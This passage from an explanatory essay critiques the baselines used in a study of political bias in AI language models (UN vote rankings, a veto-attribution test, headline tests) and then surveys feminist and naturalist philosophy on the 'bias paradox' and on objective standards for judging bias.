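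A member that proposed 40% of the drafts therefore gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for a yes vote and −1 × 0.4 = −0.4 for a no vote. A member that proposed 10% gets 0.45 for a yes and −0.1 for a no. It could oppose four drafts for every one it supported and still have a positive score. The ranking uses real votes, but the researchers had to decide how much each vote should count.

On this measure, China ranks first of the five on human rights. Three of the models placed China below its baseline position in all seven keyword categories, and the fourth did so in six. This shows a bias against China on human rights only if votes on failed drafts are a fair measure of a country's record. Many people would instead look at how a government treats its own citizens. Whichever standard is right, comparing the models with one another would have revealed little, because they largely agreed about China.

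### Who would have cast the veto?

In the veto test, the researchers told the models to imagine that one permanent member had vetoed a resolution that actually passed, and asked which member it most likely was. On average, Mistral's model named Russia 584 times out of about 654, or 89%. Llama and Qwen also named Russia most often, while GPT-4o-mini named the US about 394 times and Russia about 240. No model named the UK more than twice on average.

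Choi and colleagues reason that because nobody vetoed these resolutions, naming any member can count as bias against it. But the question requires the model to name one, so under this rule a model that chose at random would be biased against all five. When they interpret the results, Choi and colleagues instead look for answers concentrated on one member, which in effect makes equal attribution the baseline.

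Equal attribution is the wrong baseline if some members use the veto more than others. If one member had cast 60 of the last 100 vetoes, another 30 and the other three ten between them, the first member would be the best answer to "who most likely vetoed this?" whenever the resolution's text gave no further clue. A model that always gave that answer would be right 60% of the time, and one that spread its answers equally would be right 20% of the time. The researchers' own rankings suggest that the members do differ, since either Russia or the US comes last in all 15.

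This result doesn't show that the models are unbiased. A model that estimated Russia's share of vetoes at 60% and one that estimated it at 99% could both name Russia every time, so the test can't distinguish an accurate view from an exaggerated one. A better test would be to ask for a probability for each member and compare it with that member's share of real vetoes on similar subjects.

The headline test has a milder form of the same problem. The models saw the voting record before they wrote. If Russia had blocked a draft, an accurate headline might well mention it, and would then resemble the headlines that show Russia in opposition. All four models' headlines leaned slightly that way for Russia.

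### Antony's bias paradox

The people who choose baselines have biases of their own. Antony traces her "bias paradox" to the 1980s, when feminist scholars showed that men's dominance of fields such as history and biology had distorted the work done there. Many feminist philosophers also argued that nobody can achieve an impartial "view from nowhere". But if everyone is partial, it is hard to see how feminists could criticise male scholars for being partial.

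Engqvist (2020), in *The Bias Paradox*, sets out a version of the argument against standpoint theories, which hold that some social positions, often those of oppressed groups, allow people to see society more clearly. In simplified form, it runs:

1. All knowledge depends on the knower's social position.
2. Some positions give a less distorted view than others.
3. If the first claim is true, nobody can know that the second one is.

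Someone who accepts all three has to say that some views are less distorted than others while admitting that nobody can know this. The problem extends beyond feminism. Deborah Heikes argues in *The bias paradox* that anyone who gives up the ideal of pure neutrality seems to have to either return to it or accept that "anything goes".

### Good biases lead towards the truth

Antony's answer is naturalist, meaning that she treats how people gain knowledge as a scientific question. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytic Feminism* explains, she rejects neutrality as an ideal and distinguishes good biases from bad ones by whether they lead towards the truth or away from it, which people can investigate. For example, the visual system's assumption that light comes from above works well outdoors but fails on a shaded disc printed on a page. People can discover this error without unbiased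 vision by touching the page.

She also offers a new account of objectivity, in which inquirers need assumptions but should try not to have a stake in the result. For example, tobacco companies shouldn't pay for research on smoking, and a party official shouldn't run an election. Since almost everyone has a stake in something, Antony wants inquirers with many different interests, so that no group with a common interest controls the inquiry. By this standard, a company that measures its own chatbot's political neutrality is poorly placed to be objective, however careful its method.

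One objection is that Antony's answer is circular, since people have to use their existing biases to find out which biases lead to the truth. Quine, the philosopher whose approach Antony follows, accepted this circularity. He compared inquirers to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, who can replace any plank while standing on the others but can't replace them all at once.

Clough (2004), in *Having It All*, thinks Quine's approach still leaves too much room for doubt because it places private sensations between people's beliefs and the world, so a sceptic can always ask whether the sensations are accurate. She thinks feminists make a similar mistake when they describe values as filters through which people see the facts, because nobody can remove a filter to check it.

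Her example is the biologist Ruth Bleier, who spent more than eight chapters showing that sexist theories in sociobiology rested on poor evidence. Yet Bleier described her own "counter facts" as no freer of values than the facts she was attacking. Clough replies that the evidence was enough, and that Bleier, though she could have been wrong like any scientist, had no reason to treat her conclusions as just another point of view.

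This is convincing when the dispute is about facts. If a hiring program predicts that women will sell less and they don't, the sales figures show that the prediction was wrong, whatever the auditor's politics. It is less clear what evidence could settle how many pictures of nurses should show men. Scheman (2013), in *Reply to Louise Antony*, agrees with Antony that the problems are political but disputes the idea that finding methods for reaching the truth comes before political criticism.

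### Other replies to the paradox

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* describes three ways to argue that some biases are harmless or even useful. One is the pragmatic argument that evidence determines what is true, while values help determine which questions are worth asking and which truths are useful to people. On this view, an auditor's concern for older workers is a good reason to test whether a program rejects them, but it mustn't affect how she counts the rejections.

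A procedural reply is that people with different biases can weed out bad biases as a group if they have to answer one another's criticism, even though none of them is neutral. This has the same weakness as the three thermometers, because nobody in the group will notice a bias that everyone shares. Critics who differ from one another are therefore preferable, but they may still share the bias in question.

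A moral realist says that value judgements can be true or false and that evidence bears on them. If so, people can be wrong about how a hiring program ought to treat women, as well as about how it does. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson suggests that we can recognise that values have corrupted an inquiry when they make it impossible to discover that the values themselves are mistaken. For example, women mathematicians who test the claim that women can't do mathematics have to assume that they themselves can, but they avoid dogmatism by letting anyone check their calculations.

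In his own reply, Engqvist distinguishes two kinds of justification. He imagines a company asking two employees whether skin colour affects a person's chance of becoming its chief executive. Magnus, who is white and grew up wealthy, says no, because he knows his colleagues and is sure they would treat everyone fairly. Henry, who isn't white and went to a poor school, says yes, because many people of colour never get the education the job requires. Both are "subjectively" justified, because each man's answer fits what he already believes. Only Henry is also "objectively" justified, because only his reasons are of a kind that leads to the truth.

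This shows that two people can both depend on their backgrounds while one of them sees more clearly, so the claims in the paradox don't contradict each other. But we still can't tell which person is Henry, just as we can know that a scale has a definite bias without knowing what that bias is. To find out who is right, the company would need evidence that doesn't depend on either man's impressions, such as who gets the necessary education and whom the company promotes.

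### Relativism or an open standard

Someone unsatisfied by these replies could become a relativist about bias and say that "biased" only means "departs from my standard". MatGPT is the program that rejected Mary because she didn't resemble the successful mathematicians in its records. On the relativist view, Mary could call it biased and its makers could call it unbiased without either being mistaken. But if Mary is only reporting which standard she prefers, she gives the makers no reason to change anything.

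The alternative is to state the standard and defend it. Bias is then relative to a standard, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion. A train passenger can be moving at 150 km/h relative to the track and at rest relative to her seat, and both statements are true. In the same way, the share of women in the nurse pictures is far above parity and slightly above the American workforce figure, whatever anyone thinks of either standard.

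People may still disagree about which standard the pictures should meet, but they can give reasons that others can assess, such as what the pictures are for and who will see them. Stating the standard also lets readers apply a different one. Choi and colleagues say what they count as unbiased in their veto test, so a reader who thinks equal attribution is the wrong baseline can explain why and judge the same answers against the members' real veto records.
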